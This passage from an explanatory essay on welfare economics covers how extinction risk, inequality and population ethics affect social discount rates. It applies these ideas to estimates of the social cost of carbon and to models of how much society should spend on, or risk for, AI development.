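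Suppose a payer at the start of life invests for someone who will be 40 years into life when the payoff arrives. The beneficiary's own rate is 4%, and the birth discount rate is 1%. For a 50-year project, the beneficiary's rate contributes 4% × 40/50 and the birth discount rate contributes 1% × 10/50, for a total of 3.4%. For a 400-year project, the total is only 1.3%, and most of it comes from the birth discount rate, which cannot be observed in any market. Gollier and Hammitt would stop using market rates after 20 or 30 years because of the lack of safe assets with longer maturities.

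### When extinction risk belongs in the discount rate

The calculations so far assume that there will be people to benefit. In the working paper's Example 2, humanity faces the same probability of extinction every year. Under total utilitarianism, this probability adds to the discount rate. A risk of 0.1% a year raises the rate by 0.1 percentage points, and a payoff a century from now then has about a 90% chance of reaching anyone. If the 1% that the UK Treasury used to include for catastrophic risk were all extinction risk, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a century.

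Average utilitarianism also adds the population growth rate to the discount rate. A gain to one person raises the average by less when the history contains more people, and a history long enough to include a person in the distant future contains many. With a hazard of 0.1% and population growth of 1% a year, this effect adds about 1.2 percentage points over a horizon of 1,000 years. Over a century it adds about 2.5 points, well above the population growth rate, because the model doesn't count people who lived in the past and so gives present people very high priority if extinction comes soon.

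Antoine Bommier and Zuber showed in 2008 that aversion to catastrophe can justify substantial discounting even if the annual risk of extinction is tiny. Suppose society scores a history with total wellbeing U as 1 − e^(−0.02U), and each year that humanity survives adds 1 to U. An extra unit of wellbeing matters most in histories that end early, because U is low. People living in year t exist only in histories that last at least that long, so a gain to them counts for less the later they live. The discount rate on wellbeing is 2% plus the annual risk of extinction. If that risk is 0.1%, the rate is 2.1%, and if it is one in a million, the rate is still about 2%.

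The 2% applies to small gains in wellbeing at given probabilities of survival, so it doesn't imply that people who dread extinction should care less about preventing it. In *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015) compare a model that discounts future utility with one with aversion to catastrophe but no pure time preference. Both can explain the same economy as long as pollution doesn't affect the risk of collapse. Méjean et al. note in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* that when pollution does affect that risk, the choice of model greatly affects how much pollution society should prevent.

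In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo (2019) gives two conditions for including a hazard in the discount rate. The hazard must come from outside the model, and if it occurs, the outcome afterwards must be equally good or bad whichever policy society chose. Tarsney accepts discounting for risks outside our control, but thinks there are few of them. Even the risk from asteroids depends on technology, and the risks we can't affect, such as a nearby supernova, are so small that they would barely change the rate.

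### What it is worth to prevent extinction

A policy that makes extinction less likely changes the probabilities of different futures, but a discount rate is calculated with those probabilities held fixed. Using a lower extinction risk in the discount rate would raise the present value of every other project, but it wouldn't show how much to pay for the reduction in risk.

Fleurbaey and Zuber calculate this amount directly. Suppose a policy moves a small probability q from a worse future s to a better one s′, and costs a present person i an amount ε. The expected score rises by q × (W(s′) − W(s)) and falls by ε × E(Wᵢ), where E(Wᵢ) is the payer's expected priority. If these are equal,

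ε/q = (W(s′) − W(s)) / E(Wᵢ)

They call this ratio the social value of risk reduction. It resembles the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If the ratio is 500, society would have person i pay up to 0.5 to shift 0.001 of probability.

When both futures contain the same people and differ only slightly, the ratio is approximately the discounted sum of everyone's consumption gains, so discount rates are still useful. The approximation is inaccurate for large differences. If u(c) = 1 − 1/c, raising someone's consumption from 1 to 20 increases their wellbeing by 0.95. Valuing all 19 extra units at the person's initial marginal utility would give 19, which is 20 times the actual gain.

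Preventing extinction is also difficult to value because it adds people. Under critical-level utilitarianism, each added person contributes (u(c) − ū)/u′(cᵢ) to the social value of risk reduction, where c is the added person's consumption, ū is the critical level and cᵢ is the payer's consumption. For example, if the payer consumes 10 and has a marginal utility of 0.01, and the added person would consume 20 and have a wellbeing of 0.95, then the added life is worth 0.95/0.01 = 95 units of present consumption with a critical level of 0, but −1 with a critical level of 0.96. Average utilitarianism gives a value of about 5 if everyone else has the same wellbeing as the payer.

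The critical level doesn't affect the discount rate, because total and critical-level utilitarianism give everyone the same priority. Two governments could therefore agree on the rate for every ordinary project and still disagree about whether to prevent extinction. If survival would add a billion people like the one in the example, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 95,000 units of present consumption with a critical level of 0. With a critical level of 0.96, the same reduction is as bad as losing 1,000 units.

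With a critical level of 0, the value also grows in proportion to the number of future people, which could justify enormous sacrifices today. Mintz-Woo worries that without discounting, people now would become "slaves to the future", and he sees a low positive discount rate on wellbeing as a partial remedy. Tarsney would rather decide separately how much people today can be required to sacrifice for the future. His approach is better for policies that reduce extinction risk, because a discount rate high enough to rule out extreme sacrifices would also make cheap precautions look less worthwhile.

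## Estimates for climate change and AI

Two studies of climate change show how much inequality and extinction risk can matter in practice.

### Inequality and extinction in climate models

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To find out how inequality affects it, van der Ploeg, Emmerling and Groom (2023), in *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty*, replace average consumption at each date with its equally distributed equivalent. If average consumption grows at rate g and median consumption at g − h, their discount rate is

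ρ + ω × (g − ηh)

Here η measures aversion to inequality within a generation, and ω measures aversion to inequality between generations. If average consumption grows by 2% a year, median consumption grows by 1.8%, and η and ω are both 2, rising inequality lowers the discount rate by 0.8 percentage points.

The model matches market interest rates and risk premiums, and allows for rare economic disasters. Without inequality, the social cost of carbon in 2020 is $125 per tonne. It drops to $81 if global inequality declines in line with past trends, and rises to $213 if inequality increases. Inequality affects the estimate about as much as the risk of economic disasters does. The main estimates account for inequality within each generation, but not for whether warming harms the poor more than the rich.

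Fleurbaey and Zuber co-wrote the other study, Méjean et al., in which climate change can cause extinction. Méjean et al. compare climate policies that differ in cost and in their effect on extinction risk. They use no pure time preference, but vary inequality aversion and the value placed on a larger population. Extinction risk affects the choice of policy more than climate damage does. Ambitious policies usually do better if society values large populations and has little aversion to inequality, but in some cases greater inequality aversion favours them.

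An example shows why the effect can reverse. Suppose a policy reduces one person's consumption and makes it more likely that another person, who would consume 20, will exist. Adding a person who consumes 2 is neutral. The table shows the smallest increase in the probability of the new life that would make the policy worthwhile.

| Payer's consumption | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10 to 9 | 4.6% | 2.5% |
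| Falls from 3 to 2.5 | 7.9% | 14.8% |

A higher η reduces both the payer's loss and the value of the new life. The loss shrinks more than the value if the payer is rich, which makes the policy look better, and less if the payer is poor, which makes it look worse.

### If AI makes growth faster but less equal

None of the economic models of AI discussed below uses Fleurbaey and Zuber's formula, so the discount rates here are illustrations, not published estimates. Suppose two equally large groups consume the same amount today, and AI makes average consumption grow by 5% a year for 30 years, to about 4.5 times its present level. If one group gets all the gain, its members will consume eight times as much as they do now, while the others will be no better off. The table assumes total utilitarianism with η = 2.

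| Who gains from growth | Who receives the project's payoff | Discount rate | Present value of 1,000 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | Everyone equally | 10% | 50 |
| One group | Everyone equally | 2.3% | 508 |
| One group | Everyone, in proportion to consumption | 6.9% | 126 |
| One group | Only those left behind | 0% | 1,000 |
| One group | Only the winners | 13.8% | 16 |

Retraining people whom AI leaves behind would be worth about 60 times as much as an investment with the same expected payoff that benefits only the winners. The Ramsey formula, which uses average growth, would give both projects a discount rate of 10%.

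This example is more extreme than most forecasts. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe four scenarios for the US economy over the next 30 years, without giving their probabilities. In three of them, all the extra income from AI goes to the richest fifth, but other people benefit from the growth that would have happened anyway. In two of these three, GDP is 16% higher than it would otherwise have been, and in the third it is higher still. By contrast, Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider growth rates of 5–40% a year, but only for an economy in which AI has taken over the important decisions.

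Inequality also matters in the more moderate scenarios. Suppose that everyone's consumption would grow by 1.5% a year without AI, that the richest fifth now consume half the total, and that everyone shares a project's costs and benefits equally. The discount rate would be 3% without AI. If AI raised everyone's consumption by a further 16% over 30 years, the rate would be 4%. If the richest fifth received all of this gain, the rate would be only 3.02%, because the people with the highest priority would be no richer than without AI.

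The discount rate also depends on what governments do with the gains. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if the extra income goes to the richest fifth, who pay higher tax rates, federal debt after 30 years will be lower than currently projected by 49% of GDP. A government could spend some of this money on poorer people, which would move the rate back towards 4%. AI could also reduce inequality by helping less educated workers most, a possibility that Dynan and colleagues mention but don't model. The rate would then be above 4%.

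### One-off and continuing extinction risks

Suppose AI brings a 10% risk of extinction in the next few years, after which the danger is over. Benefits after that period have a 90% chance of reaching anyone, however distant they are. The risk adds 0.2 percentage points to the discount rate for a project that pays off in 50 years, but only 0.04 points if it pays off in 300. A continuing risk of 0.21% a year also leaves a 90% chance of surviving 50 years, but the chance of surviving 300 years is 53%. A near-term danger from AI is therefore a poor reason to discount the far future heavily.

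In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study a continuing risk of extinction. They point out that births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. A family line of constant size, with no other reason for impatience, therefore discounts the future at a rate exactly equal to the annual risk of extinction. They conclude that recognising a higher risk makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction.

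Some policies are worth less when the risk of extinction is higher. If each year of survival is equally valuable and the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to survive for about 1,000 years. Reducing this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth one year of survival. If the annual risk is 1%, humanity can expect only 100 years, and the same reduction is worth a tenth of a year.

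But the argument doesn't apply to a one-off risk. Cutting such a risk from 10% to 9% preserves as much of the expected future as cutting it from 2% to 1%. Growiec and Prettner also exempt interventions that people believe will reduce the risk. This exception is large because it includes the policies they most want to encourage, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI.

### How much to spend on reducing AI risk

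If people will pay $10,000 each to reduce their risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, the value of a statistical life is $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to extinction. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

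This is a special case of Fleurbaey and Zuber's social value of risk reduction. Suppose the same people are alive in both futures but all die early in the worse one, and society gives no weight to anyone born later. The difference between the two futures' scores is then the wellbeing everyone would have had in the years they lose. Dividing this by the payer's marginal utility converts it into money. If people are identical, the result is the value of a statistical life multiplied by the population.

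Jones adds a model of what the spending achieves. If s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, the best value of s satisfies

s/(1 − s) = E × R × L

E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. R is the risk that remains, and L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of current consumption.

In the baseline case of the March 2025 draft, AI poses a one-off 1% risk of extinction in ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. A life is worth 180 years of consumption today, η is 2, and Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. At this level of spending, E is 0.275 and L is about 103, so the right-hand side is 0.275 × 0.67% × 103, or 0.19, the same as 0.158/0.842.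 If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

These shares are too high for the benefits Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at current GDP, but reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 to each person if a life is worth $10 million. The shares are too high because the draft's model includes the effect of ten years of spending but subtracts the cost of only one. The last column of the table corrects this and leaves Jones's other assumptions unchanged.

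| Case | Best share of GDP in the draft | Best share with ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% risk (baseline) | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0% |
| 1% risk, with weight on one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With all costs included, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.4%. The best share is 8.3% for a risk of 5% and 15.8% for a risk of 10%, so Jones's shares are right for risks ten times as large as those in the draft.

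Jones also concludes in the published version that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered, even without weight on future generations. Under the baseline assumptions and with ten years of costs, this much spending is justified only if the risk is at least 2.6%. The median estimate in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites was higher, at 5% or 10% depending on the question. The case for spending heavily is still strong for anyone who accepts these estimates, but someone who puts the risk at 1% would need to give some weight to future generations to justify it.

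### Risking extinction for faster growth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk society should accept in exchange for growth. In the main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% risk of extinction. Another year of AI is worthwhile if a year of life is worth less than ten times a person's annual consumption. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption today.

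If η is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, when consumption is about 55 times higher and the cumulative risk is 33%. If η is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when the cumulative risk is about 4%. If η is 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, when the risk is about 2%. When η is higher, extra consumption soon adds too little to wellbeing to compensate for the risk of losing everything. Jones also finds that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI lengthens people's lives.

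In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner find even greater sensitivity to η. They assume that AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that time preference is 3%. Society would then accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% if η is 1, but only 0.28% if η is 1.5 and about 0.001% if η is 2.

They also calculate how much of its consumption society would give up every year, for ever, to avoid extinction. The table shows their results for η = 1 and growth of 30%.

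| Time preference | To avoid certain extinction in 100 years | To avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | 98% |
| 3% | 92% | 87% |
| 5% | 27% | 81% |

Time preference matters much more for the delayed extinction, because a rate of 5% a year gives wellbeing a century from now less than 1% of the weight of wellbeing today. None of Fleurbaey and Zuber's four criteria includes pure time preference, so none supports the 27% figure.

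Greater patience can make society less cautious. If η is 1, reducing time preference from 5% to 1% raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 34% to 69%, because a more patient society puts more value on the centuries of rapid growth that would follow if it survived.

### Who pays and whose lives count

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, models society as one representative person. Growiec and Prettner's general welfare function allows for inequality aversion, but their calculations leave it out. In Fleurbaey and Zuber's approach, the amount worth spending depends on who pays. If η is 2 and the people who pay consume twice the average, taking a dollar from them reduces wellbeing a quarter as much as taking a dollar from an average person. In Jones's model with ten years of costs, spending would then be worthwhile for risks above 0.6%, rather than 2.4%. Some precautions could therefore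 be worth their cost if funded by a tax on people who become rich from AI, but not if everyone paid equally.

The models also depend on what society loses if humanity goes extinct. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari (2025) questions whether extinction is equivalent to the death of everyone alive. On Fleurbaey and Zuber's approach, extinction can be worse or less bad than those deaths, depending on the critical level.

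Growiec and Prettner's results are sensitive to a similar choice. They assign extinction a score of zero, so they need to decide the minimum amount a person must consume for survival to be better than extinction. Their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. When η is 1.5, this puts wellbeing so close to its upper limit that faster growth can add almost nothing. If people consumed only 47 times the minimum, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction would be about 9% instead of 0.28%.

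Lashkari also asks about catastrophes that don't kill everyone, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. Fleurbaey and Zuber's formula can cover these because it compares the scores of any two futures. But their approach doesn't provide the probability of a catastrophe or the effect of spending on that probability, both of which the analyst must specify in Jones's model.

The effect of spending is especially uncertain. If a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the avoidable risk, spending would be worthwhile in Jones's model for risks above about 1%, even with ten years of costs. If it would eliminate only 20%, the risk would have to be above 7%. Both of Jones's values are assumptions, since nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk of extinction from AI.
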